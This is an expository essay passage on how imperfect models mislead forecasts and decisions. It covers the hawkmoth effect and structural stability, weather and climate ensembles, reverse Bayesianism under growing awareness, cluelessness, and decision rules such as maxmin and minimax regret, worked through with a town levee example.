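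At weeks 2 and 4, the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. By week 8 they barely overlapped, so the logistic map gave high probabilities to outcomes that would not happen and very low ones to what did happen.

Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,048 randomly chosen starting points and used relative entropy to measure the gap between the two forecasts at week 8. The forecasts roughly agreed in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the relative entropy was 7 or more, which means the outcomes the logistic map favoured were typically at least about 1,100 times as probable under that map as under the true law. A forecaster who did not know the true law could not tell which forecasts were bad.

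In the example that Frigg and colleagues followed for longer, the two forecasts were similar again at weeks 16 and 32, because both had spread over most of the pond's range. They then contained little information but were no longer misleading. Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this elsewhere. The climate, for example, has no fixed long-run pattern for a forecast to settle into.

### The casino

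The forecasts at week 4 looked close enough to use, so Frigg and colleagues tested them in a simulated casino. The house takes bets on which bin the population will be in four weeks later, and sets its odds using the logistic map. If the map gives a bin a 10% chance, a winning £1 bet pays £10. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and have no information that the house lacks. In each round, every gambler bets a tenth of his money on events in his own range of probability. The first bets on events the house gives more than a 50% chance, the second on those between 25% and 50%, and so on down to the ninth, who bets on events with a chance of 1 in 256 or less.

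After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the house £1 million and ran the game from 2,048 different starts. The house went bankrupt within a few rounds in most runs, and it never lasted more than 40.

The house risks especially large losses on events to which its model gives a very low probability. If only one of the model's 1,024 runs ends in a certain bin, the house offers odds of 1,024, and a winning £100 bet on that bin pays £102,400. A real bookmaker or insurer would also charge a margin to cover its own ignorance, but the house doesn't. Frigg and colleagues tried adding one by setting a minimum probability for every event when calculating the odds. Two gamblers still made money with a minimum of 5%, one with 10%, and none with 20%.

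The resulting numbers are not probabilities. With a minimum of 20%, the house might price an event at 95% and its opposite at 20%, which add up to 115%. Frigg and colleagues suggest that the minimum a house needs measures how inadequate its model is, but they leave open how to make decisions with such numbers.

### Structural stability

One simulated pond cannot show that other models behave the same way, so Frigg and colleagues turn to structural stability, a concept that the Soviet mathematicians Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontrjagin introduced in 1937. A system is structurally stable if, after any small enough change to its equations, the overall pattern of its old paths can be stretched into the new pattern without tearing.

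A pendulum without friction is not structurally stable. On a graph of its speed against its angle, each swing traces the same closed loop. With any friction, the path becomes a spiral that ends at rest, a shape that stretching the loop cannot produce.

In 1962 Mauricio Peixoto proved that, for a broad class of two-dimensional systems, every system has structurally stable systems arbitrarily close to it. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some higher-dimensional systems have no structurally stable ones near them. Weather and climate models have far more than two dimensions. Frigg and colleagues conclude that people should assume a nonlinear model is not structurally stable unless those who use it for prediction show that it is. Thompson adds that mathematicians have proved structural stability only under conditions that no climate simulation meets, so better physics in a complex model may not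 make its output more accurate.

Frigg and colleagues say they know of no rigorous proof that forecasts from slightly different laws drift apart whenever the true law is structurally unstable. They call the claim a plausible assumption, and most of the dispute has been about whether it is plausible.

### Whether the pond is typical

A pendulum with very slight friction shows why critics doubt that structural instability spoils forecasts. A forecaster who leaves out the friction will still predict the next minute almost perfectly. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, make the same point about the solar system, which is structurally unstable although astronomers predict it very well. A system is structurally unstable if every neighbourhood around it contains even one model with a different pattern of paths. The modern definition also concerns the shape of paths,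 not distances, so it gives no rate at which errors grow. By contrast, a forecaster who knows how fast a chaotic system magnifies errors in the starting state can estimate how long her forecasts will be useful.

Smale's theorem also doesn't show that most models are unstable. Defining "most" here requires a measure, a way of assigning sizes to sets, such as length for sets of points on a line. There is no natural measure for the infinite set of possible equations. Frigg and colleagues use this fact to argue against averaging the forecasts of all possible models, but it is an equally strong objection to any claim that most models near a given one will give misleading forecasts.

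Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the case against climate models as an argument by analogy with the pond. Nabergall and colleagues argue that the pond is a poor example even of structural instability. The usual definition covers only systems whose past states can be worked out from their present ones. The logistic map isn't such a system, because a pond that is 84% full could have been either 30% or 70% full the week before. The two pond laws also share the same overall pattern. Each is a single hump that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and continuous stretching can turn the paths of one into those of the other. Yet their forecasts diverge, so a shared pattern doesn't guarantee similar forecasts. Nor is one required, since the pendulum's laws have different patterns and give nearly the same forecasts.

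Nabergall and colleagues also argue that Frigg and colleagues chose a special error and a poor test of closeness. They support this with two theorems:

- Take any law that keeps a quantity within fixed bounds, and any other bounded function whatever. Adding a small enough amount of the function to the law, and rescaling the law slightly, gives a new law whose predictions one step ahead differ from the old ones by as little as one likes.
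- For any tiny number, there are infinitely many polynomials whose coefficients are all close to 1 in size or larger, but whose values between 0 and 1 never exceed that number.

By the first theorem, laws of every kind lie close to the logistic map, so it is no surprise that one of them behaves very differently. By the second, a small difference one step ahead can hide large terms that nearly cancel. In the pond, the difference between the laws is 0.08 times *r* − 5*r*² + 8*r*³ − 4*r*⁴. (Nabergall and colleagues make a slip in this piece of algebra, but the corrected version illustrates their point equally well.)

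The second theorem does little to weaken the example. Nabergall and colleagues plot the difference for *r* from −2 to 3 to show how large it becomes, but a pond cannot be less than empty or more than full. The logistic map also magnifies small errors of many kinds. For example, if the forecaster lowers the 4 in the map to 3.98, which also changes each one-week prediction by at most 0.005, and starts at 30%, he gets 63.6% at week 6 instead of 32.1%.

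A better objection, which follows from their first theorem, is that somebody has to show which errors scientists actually make. A law that doubles small gaps every week is a severe test, and small errors may do far less damage in real models.

*Structural Chaos* (Mayo-Wilson, 2015) takes a position between the two sides. It proves that ordinary chaos implies a kind of sensitivity to small changes in the equations. A set of models is "structurally mixing" at a given model if, from any starting state, other models in the set that are arbitrarily close to it can lead to any region of possible states. The first theorem shows that the set of all possible models is structurally mixing at any continuous model that is chaotic, meaning that every region of states eventually spreads into every other. It assumes that every state has others arbitrarily close to it. The second theorem extends this result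 to any smaller set that contains the chaotic model and every model that the available data could not distinguish from those in the set.

Changing a chaotic model's prediction for a single state by a tiny amount slightly shifts any path that passes through that state, and the shift then grows as a small error in the starting state would. However, few physicists would take seriously a law that jumps at one isolated point. Mayo-Wilson treats his result as a case of the problem of induction, which is that past observations never rule out every rival law. He also doubts that structural instability is the right counterpart to chaos, because none of its definitions use probability and nearly all constrain only one step in time.

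In *Climate modelling and structural stability*, Lam (2021) defends part of the original worry. A difference in overall pattern can matter even without chaos, for example if the real climate has long-run states that the model lacks. But he accepts that Smale's theorem allows for whole classes of structurally stable climate models. He recommends asking whether a particular prediction is stable enough for its purpose, since requiring structural stability in general might disqualify most climate models.

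Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail. They restate their claim to say that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural model error limits in principle its ability to give probabilities that people can act on. This is more modest than the 2014 paper's central claim that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model's forecasts. The restated claim leaves open how many useful models are unstable, and whether the limits apply to forecasts for next week or for a thousand years ahead.

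### Weather and climate

Weather forecasting is a good test because its models are nonlinear and imperfect, and their forecasts can be checked every day. Nabergall and colleagues agree that model errors are the main source of growing error in weather forecasts. They point out that forecasts could not otherwise have improved so quickly, since much of the improvement comes from representing atmospheric processes better. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade, meaning a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. This record is hard to reconcile with the broadest version of the hawkmoth claim. It also counts against Thompson's warning as a general rule, although better physics is not guaranteed to help in any single case.

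Weather offices, unlike the pond forecaster, start again from new observations several times a day and can compare thousands of old forecasts with what happened. If it rained on only 60% of the days when a model gave an 80% chance of rain, the office can lower the model's next 80% forecast. The casino could have adjusted its odds in the same way, but with only an average correction, it would not have known which forecasts were the worst.

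Small differences in model structure can still change an important forecast. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the American coast in October 2012, the ensemble of the European weather centre, ECMWF, correctly indicated that it would come ashore near New York. The ensemble of the American centre, NCEP, showed it heading out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues attribute the disagreement more to small structural differences between the models than to uncertainty about the starting state. The two centres also estimate the starting state differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model structure. But each centre had varied its own starting state many times, and the American ensemble still missed the landfall.

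Climate projections for the 2080s have no comparable record of successes and failures, and they describe a warmer climate than people have ever measured. UKCP09, a set of official British projections, gave probabilities for quantities such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080, with detail down to 5 kilometres. Frigg and colleagues think errors in the model's structure make such precise probabilities unreliable. They also stress that this casts no doubt on human-caused warming, which basic physics and observations support.

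Nabergall and colleagues are wary of regional projections too, but they blame known defects, such as grids too coarse to represent mountains. Some of the most serious defects are missing processes. The polar ozone hole, for example, depends on chemical reactions on the surface of high clouds, and a model without those reactions cannot produce the hole from any starting state. Scientists can look for specific defects like these, but they can do little about an undetectable error that might or might not grow.

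### When models agree

Research centres often pool the results of several models in a multi-model ensemble. These models tend to share errors, because climate scientists borrow equations and computer code from one another, tune their models to the same observations and face the same limits on computing power. If twenty models all predict a drier summer, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

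Suppose twenty models are each typically wrong by 1°C about a region's future warming. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average of the twenty forecasts is typically wrong by only 0.22°C. Now suppose each model's error combines about 0.8°C that all the models share with about 0.6°C of its own. Averaging removes most of the individual errors but leaves the shared error intact, so the average is typically wrong by 0.81°C, hardly better than a single model. The spread of the forecasts reflects only the errors they don't share, so it makes the average look far more accurate than it is.

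In the extreme case of the ozone hole, all models that left out the reactions on polar clouds would have predicted no hole, so their agreement would have been worthless as evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models differ in the part that might be wrong, or when scientists can explain the physical reason for it. Disagreement is often more useful. In the week before Sandy, a planner who saw both ensembles would have known that the storm might hit New York and that at least one model was badly wrong about its path.

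Weighting the models by their probability of being true does not solve the problem, because all of them may be wrong and, as Frigg and colleagues point out, nobody can define the class of all possible models. Multi-model ensembles can still be useful, but the range of their results is better read as the minimum uncertainty than as the full uncertainty.

### Whether complex systems can be modelled at all

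Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that no mathematical model can be adequate to a complex system, such as an organism or a human brain, and conclude that no computer will ever match human intelligence. Complex systems take in energy from outside, have no fixed boundaries and can develop new kinds of behaviour, so data from their past may not represent their future.

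If an "adequate" model is one good enough for useful predictions, the weather is a counterexample to Landgrebe and Smith's claim. The atmosphere takes in energy from the sun and exchanges heat and water with the sea, yet forecasters predict it well several days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith are probably right if an adequate model must reproduce everything the system will ever do, but few scientists need such a model. We can easily predict that London will be warmer next July than next January, but we can't at present predict which July day will be the hottest. Both predictions are about the same atmosphere, so we can't use a general claim about complex systems to tell which one is possible.

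The conclusion about computers also depends on the premise that a machine must contain an adequate model of the brain to match what the brain does, but chess programs beat every human champion without one.

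## Possibilities the model leaves out

Averaging twenty models doesn't help with an event that none of them includes. A town engineer who has never thought about the old dam bursting is unaware of the possibility, which is different from considering it unlikely. She doesn't know that her forecast is missing anything. Offering her a bet on the dam can't measure her belief, because the offer would make her aware that it could burst.

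Unawareness differs from cognitive closure because the engineer would understand the danger as soon as somebody mentioned it. When the economist Oliver Hart planned to build his home, he didn't foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted. He knew about driveways and regulations but hadn't connected the two.

### Savage's small worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility theory its best-known foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from a list of states of the world, each of which specifies everything that matters to a decision. An act produces one consequence in each state. Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, she acts as if she assigned probabilities to the states and chose the act with the highest expected utility.

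Savage did not think anyone could list every possible state of the world. Taken to its extreme, the proverb "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one policy now for the rest of his life, covering every possible turn of events. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that people could not even plan a picnic that way. Instead, they work with small worlds, which are simplified decision problems that lump many states together.

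In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between a saloon car, a convertible and no car. If he treats each as a definite pleasure, he leaves out events that affect how much he would enjoy it. The convertible is worth having only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want neither car if an illness in the family left him short of money. In the larger world that includes these events, owning a convertible is a gamble rather than the sure outcome it was in Jones's small world.

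Savage found that a person's choices could meet all his conditions in a small world and still imply different probabilities from those she would hold in the larger one. He could not give a general rule for choosing a good small world, and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience. A town can use his theory to weigh the rent of a flood barrier against the chance of heavy rain, but not to decide whether to put dams on the list.

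### Why a list of states cannot represent unawareness

Economists also use lists of states to model knowledge. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it occurs in every state she considers possible. It is tempting to treat unawareness as a double gap in knowledge: the engineer doesn't know that the dam will burst, and doesn't know that she doesn't know. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that models of this kind cannot represent unawareness properly. They made three assumptions:

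- Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event. The engineer may suspect that she has missed something, but not that it is the dam.
- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The first assumption is about things a person has not foreseen, rather than things she has heard of but doesn't understand. A doctor in the 1940s did not foresee AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known she didn't know.

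Standard models also assume that people always know that one of the states on the list is the real one. This conflicts with the other three assumptions:

1. Suppose that in some state the engineer is unaware of the dam bursting. Call this fact about her *U*.
2. By the third assumption, she is unaware of *U*.
3. By the first assumption, she doesn't know that she doesn't know *U*.
4. By the second assumption, she never knows *U*. The event "she doesn't know *U*" therefore occurs in every state, so it is the same set as the whole list.
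5. Step 3 then means that she doesn't know the event made up of the whole list, but the standard assumption says that she always knows it.

The engineer can therefore never be unaware of anything. Replacing the standard assumption with weaker ones doesn't help much. Suppose, for example, that anyone who is aware of an event knows obvious truths about it, such as "if the dam bursts, it bursts". Then an engineer who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

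Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Sherlock Holmes example. A human intruder would make the dog bark, and a canine intruder would make the cat howl. Both animals are silent, so Holmes knows nobody came. Watson doesn't notice what the silence means and still thinks all three cases are possible. He doesn't know there was a human intruder, and doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But in the same model he is aware that he is unaware of it, which is absurd.

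The theorem applies only to standard models, in which every state makes each claim true or false, and two claims that are true in the same states count as the same claim. Step 4 uses this to equate a complicated fact about the engineer's mind with a trivial truth. One way out is to give the engineer a list of her own, on which "the dam bursts" is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) presents a generalised model in which several people can be unaware of different things. Whoever writes such a model still has to know what each person is missing, so the model is more useful for describing other people's unawareness than for discovering one's own.

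### Making room for a discovery

Bayes' rule can move probability between the possibilities on a list, but it provides no way to add one. Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism* that a person who discovers a new possibility should keep the ratios between the old ones. Suppose the town's residents think there is a 75% chance that heavy rain will cause the next flood and a 25% chance that melting snow will. They then hear about the dam and assign a 20% chance to a dam burst causing the flood. The old probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 60% and 20%, so rain is still three times as likely as melting snow. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out possibilities and scales up the rest. Reverse Bayesianism is the reverse of this process, so if the residents later ruled out the dam, they would return to 75% and 25%.

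Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choice. People maximise expected utility both before and after the discovery. The discovery doesn't change how they rank lotteries with known odds, or how they rank options whose outcomes differ only in the old states. Together these conditions imply that the ratios between the old states' probabilities stay the same.

They define each state by the consequence that every act would have. If the town can rent a barrier or not, and can stay dry or flood, there are four states. If it learns of a third consequence, such as contaminated water, there are nine. If it instead learns of a third act, such as dredging the river, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. A new consequence can take probability away from the old states, whereas a new act only divides the probability each one already had.

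The rule also covers new links between known acts and known consequences. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever bred in the water. Once people understood the link, they had to give a positive probability to something they had treated as impossible.

Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the 20% for the dam has to come from somewhere else. Ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply the prior either, as they point out, but a Bayesian has to choose a prior only once, while the town has to choose a new number after every discovery. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended the theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine.

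In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in an experiment. Participants did not systematically depart from it when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually abandoned their old model for a very different one.

### Discoveries that should change the ratio

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two cases that have the same form but need different answers. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give each man a 50% chance of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you give this person 20%, it is natural to lower the landlord and Bob to 40% each. The chance that the singer is a tenant then rises from 50% to 60%.

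In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads 50% and the lion 50%. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 20%, heads should stay at 50% and the lion should fall to 30%. Keeping heads and the lion equal, as with Bob and the landlord, would give tails a 60% chance on a fair coin.

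You started with the same probabilities in both cases, so no rule based only on them can get both answers right. Mahtani thinks people often have attitudes to possibilities that have not come to mind. A first-time visitor would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend who knew the flat well would be astonished. This explains the shower case well, and perhaps also the case of an engineer who knows that old dams fail but has never thought about this one. Mahtani doesn't claim that it covers radically new concepts. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that her cases involve two stages, in which people first revise what they are aware of and then assign probabilities. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second.

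Sometimes a new possibility is also evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine that you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

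Suppose you start out thinking an affair and a friendship are equally likely, and that a secret visit has a 50% chance if it's an affair and a 5% chance if it's a friendship. The visit then makes an affair ten times as likely as a friendship. If you then realize that a party would give friends a reason to meet secretly, and raise the 5% to 25%, an affair is only twice as likely.

Another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples is nineteenth-century physicists, who had not thought of special relativity. Becoming aware of the theory would have changed their relative confidence in rival claims about the speed of light that they already understood. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that people first make room for the new idea, keeping the ratios between their old probabilities, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps to justify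 the second change. Keeping the ratios therefore seems a reasonable default when a discovery doesn't affect how the old possibilities compare, but someone has to judge whether it does.

### Estimating the chance of something new

People can sometimes use what they have already seen to estimate the chance of encountering something new. The British statistician I. J. Good published a method for doing this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose an ecologist has identified 1,000 insects from a trap, and 37 species have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is 37/1,000, or 3.7%.

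To see why, imagine that the ecologist catches one more insect, and that all 1,001 arrived in random order. The last one belongs to a new species if and only if it is the only member of its species among the 1,001. Each insect was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected number of species with a single member, divided by 1,001. The ecologist has only the first 1,000 insects, but the 37 species caught once among them give a close estimate of that expected number. In general, the estimated chance that the next observation is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

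It covers all the missing species together. They might be 37 species that each make up 0.1% of the insects, or 3,700 that each make up 0.001%. The method doesn't show what they are or whether any of them stings.

Unprecedented events usually break the assumptions behind the estimate. It assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones, but a dam ages, and a new technology can create dangers that no past year could have contained. It also assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which rules out disasters that trigger one another. Finally, the observer needs a fixed way of sorting things into kinds. If a historian treats every flood as unique, all her floods are singletons and the estimated chance that the next will be new is 100%, but if she files them all under "flood", it is zero.

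Even when the assumptions hold, a small error in the estimate can have serious consequences. Suppose a town's records for a century contain many rain floods and many snowmelt floods, but no other kind. No kind of flood appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. If the dam has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting each year, the estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a burst dam might account for most of the expected damage.

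### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have considered the true theory. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted.

One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Stanford finds that Francis Galton and August Weismann, two later theorists of heredity, overlooked alternatives in similar ways. He infers that today's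 scientists are probably missing alternatives to their own fundamental theories.

Anjan Chakravartty replies that later theories often keep the parts of earlier ones that explained their success, so an unconceived rival need not overturn everything. Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods have improved, so old failures are weaker evidence about the present. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that most scientific work dates from after 1950, and that the best theories have been stable since then. Stanford has answered that modern peer review and funding may discourage scientists from exploring radical alternatives.

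Stanford's historical cases don't give a percentage like the one from the insect trap. They are few, he did not choose them at random, and the scientific profession has changed a great deal. But they are still a good reason not to treat the surviving theory as certain just because its known rivals have failed, especially when it describes things nobody can observe directly.

### Acting on "something else"

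A simple way to allow for missing possibilities is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and give it some probability. But Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood for this hypothesis, and it is hard to say how probable the data would be if the truth were something nobody has thought of.

Suppose the town gives its rain model a probability of 99% and the catch-all 1%. The river then floods on a dry day, which has a probability of one in 10,000 under the rain model. If the town gives such a flood a probability of one in 100 under the catch-all, the catch-all rises to about 50%. If it chooses one in a million, the catch-all falls to about 0.01%. The same flood makes the town either doubt its model or trust it more, depending on a number it has no good way to choose.

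In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson denies that catch-alls are defective and argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth. Even if she is right that a Bayesian can consistently use a catch-all, the town still has to decide which of the two numbers to believe.

The problem is worst for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however far in the future. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of it. Helping a stranger across the road might delay someone by a minute, change which child they later conceive and so alter history. But not helping might do the same, and we have no reason to expect either choice to turn out better. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks these effects cancel out in expectation.

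In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons for and against an action but no clear way to weigh them. A charity that distributes bed nets prevents deaths from malaria. It may also affect population growth, the local economy and how much a government spends on health, and each of these effects could do good or harm for generations. The reasons for and against aren't symmetrical, so they don't simply cancel out.

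*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) extends the worry to consequences that people have not conceived of or can describe only vaguely. DiGiovanni counts one option as better only if it comes out ahead under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details. For example, suppose project A's foreseen benefits exceed project B's by 3 units. If reasonable assumptions about everything else could shift that difference by up to 2 units either way, the total difference lies between 1 and 5, and A is better. If they could shift it by up to 10, the total lies between −7 and 13, and DiGiovanni would suspend judgment. A cautious decision rule could still choose between the projects, but that would not show that the chosen one was likely to do more good.

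DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason, and she can't compare the acts.
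3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of their acts is that coarse.

Much of the argument depends on the third premise, which corresponds to a shift of 10 units in the example rather than 2. DiGiovanni says there are few constraints on what the missing possibilities might be, and that people may be more likely to think of the ones they find interesting. He adds that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have often found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. He applies the argument to work on reducing the risks of AI, among other causes.

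The philosopher William MacAskill, among others, has suggested that unknown good and bad effects cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered consequence should change people's beliefs about the ones still unknown, so an exact balance could not last. This is a good reason to doubt an exact balance, but it doesn't show that the imbalance is large enough to reverse a decision.

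Richard Ngo objects that people face the same difficulties in ordinary life without being clueless. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday matters people understand the mechanisms well or have a record of success. He thinks understanding is too coarse when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *My soft critique of the unawareness argument, in a nutshell*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, replies that it is still unclear when understanding becomes too coarse. It adds that people could justifiably believe an act promotes the impartial good in at least some contrived situations.

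Another entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that the first premise is about what a better-informed judge would conclude, and that a person might work this out indirectly. Patients do something similar when they trust a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. However, nobody has a record of correct judgments about the whole future comparable to doctors' record of successful treatment.

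DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since a person who accepts his argument can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate. Someone who rejects the first premise might set aside the effects she is clueless about and act on the rest, which he says would arguably favour causes with nearer-term benefits. A town can inspect a dam without settling this dispute, because it is trying to protect its own streets and its engineers know a good deal about how dams fail.

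## Decision rules for people who distrust their models

The town could learn about its dam from an inspection, but it would still have to choose its flood defences using models it doesn't fully trust. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) argued that this kind of doubt differs from ordinary risk. He used "risk" when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn this year, but it knows from its records roughly how many will, so it can spread the losses over all its customers. Knight reserved "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group in this way, including most business decisions.

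Knight added that the distinction makes no difference to how people act in a single isolated case, because they turn their opinion into odds and treat it like any other probability. Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found that many people don't treat their opinions this way.

### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and you don't know the mix in the second. If you win $100 for drawing a red ball, most people would rather draw from the first urn. If black wins instead, most people still prefer the first urn.

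No probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 50% and the second implies the same about black, but the two must add up to 100%. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that many reasonable people neither follow Savage's conditions for rational choice in such cases nor wish to. When he tried his examples on leading decision theorists, Paul Samuelson followed the conditions, Jacob Marschak cheerfully broke them, and Savage himself broke them and stood by his choices.

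A second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added as a winning colour to each. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, adding the same prize to both bets should not change which one is better.

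Economists now call uncertainty about probabilities "ambiguity." Most of Ellsberg's subjects avoided it, but a minority preferred the unknown mix, and he considered them no less reasonable.

### A levee and two models

Suppose the town can keep its low levee, build a modest one that it can raise later (a simple adaptive plan), or build a high one now. A serious flood has a 1% chance each year in one hydrologist's model (A) and a 10% chance in another's (B). The table shows annual costs and losses in thousands of pounds.

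| | Low | Staged | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the levee | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Extra loss if there is a flood | 400 | 120 | 20 |
| Expected loss under model A | 4 | 13.2 | 30.2 |
| Expected loss under model B | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Average, with 80% belief in A and 20% in B | **11.2** | 15.4 | 30.6 |
| Worse of the two models | 40 | **24** | 32 |
| Worst outcome | 400 | 132 | **50** |
| Largest regret | 350 | 82 | **30** |

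The town could settle for the first levee that seems good enough, which economists call satisficing. The rules in the table compare all three.

A town that minimises expected loss combines the two models into one flood probability, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, and keeps the low levee. It would switch to Staged if it gave B a probability above about 37%, because Staged has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a flood is between 4.3% and 18%. It would never build High, because no mixture of A and B puts the chance of a flood above 10%. A rule that selects High must either ignore the probabilities or allow for models other than A and B.

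The second rule, maxmin expected utility, scores each option by its expected utility under whichever model is worse for it, then selects the option with the highest score, which is Staged. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard foundation in 1989. It also explains the preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's example. If the unknown urn could hold any mix of colours, the lowest expected prize from betting on either colour is zero, compared with $50 for the known urn.

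Ellsberg proposed a compromise between these two rules. The town would weight its best estimate by its confidence in that estimate and give the remaining weight to the worst model. At 50% confidence, Low scores 25.6 and Staged scores 19.7. Low wins only if the town's confidence in its 80/20 beliefs is above about 79%.

The last two rules don't use probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald extended the worst-outcome rule from games against an opponent to decisions under uncertainty. The rule selects High, because a town with a high levee never loses more than 50. Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one in hindsight. If there is no flood, the town with a high levee has spent 30 unnecessarily, a regret of 30. If there is a flood, the town with a staged levee loses 132 when it could have lost 50, a regret of 82. High has the smallest maximum regret,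 30, so this rule selects it too.

The result depends on whether the town calculates regret from the outcomes or from each model's expected loss. Using expected losses, the largest regrets are 16 for Low, 9.2 for Staged and 26.2 for High, so the town would choose Staged.

Regret also depends on options the town would never take. Suppose a developer offers the town 60 a year for permission to build on the flood plain, but building there would raise the town's total loss in a flood to 500. The offer has a maximum regret of 450, so the town rejects it under the rule. But the town would regret refusing it in a dry year, which raises the maximum regret of High to 90. Staged stays at 82, so the town should now build Staged under the rule. It is hard to defend changing the choice because of an offer the town has refused.

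### Treating both models as approximations

None of these rules deals directly with the possibility that A and B are both wrong. The worst-model rule assumes that one of them is right, and the worst-outcome rule ignores both. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule between the two. It calls models like A and B "structured" because people have scientific or other substantive reasons for them. Every other probability distribution is an "unstructured" model, which the town uses only to test how badly things could go if its structured models were wrong.

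The rule works as if an imaginary adversary could replace the town's models with any distribution, but had to pay for moving away from them. In terms of losses, an option's score is the largest value the adversary can reach of:

expected loss − λ × relative entropy from the nearest structured model

The town chooses the option with the lowest score. The number λ (lambda) is the price of moving away from the models, so a low λ represents a strong fear that they are wrong. For a single model, the adversary's best choice gives a score of

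λ ln E[exp(loss/λ)]

where E is the average under that model. With several models, the town uses the one that gives the highest score, which for every levee is B.

| λ | Low | Staged | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 40 | **24** | 32 |
| 200 | 98.8 | **27.8** | 32.1 |
| 100 | 185.0 | 32.9 | **32.2** |
| Close to zero | 400 | 132 | **50** |

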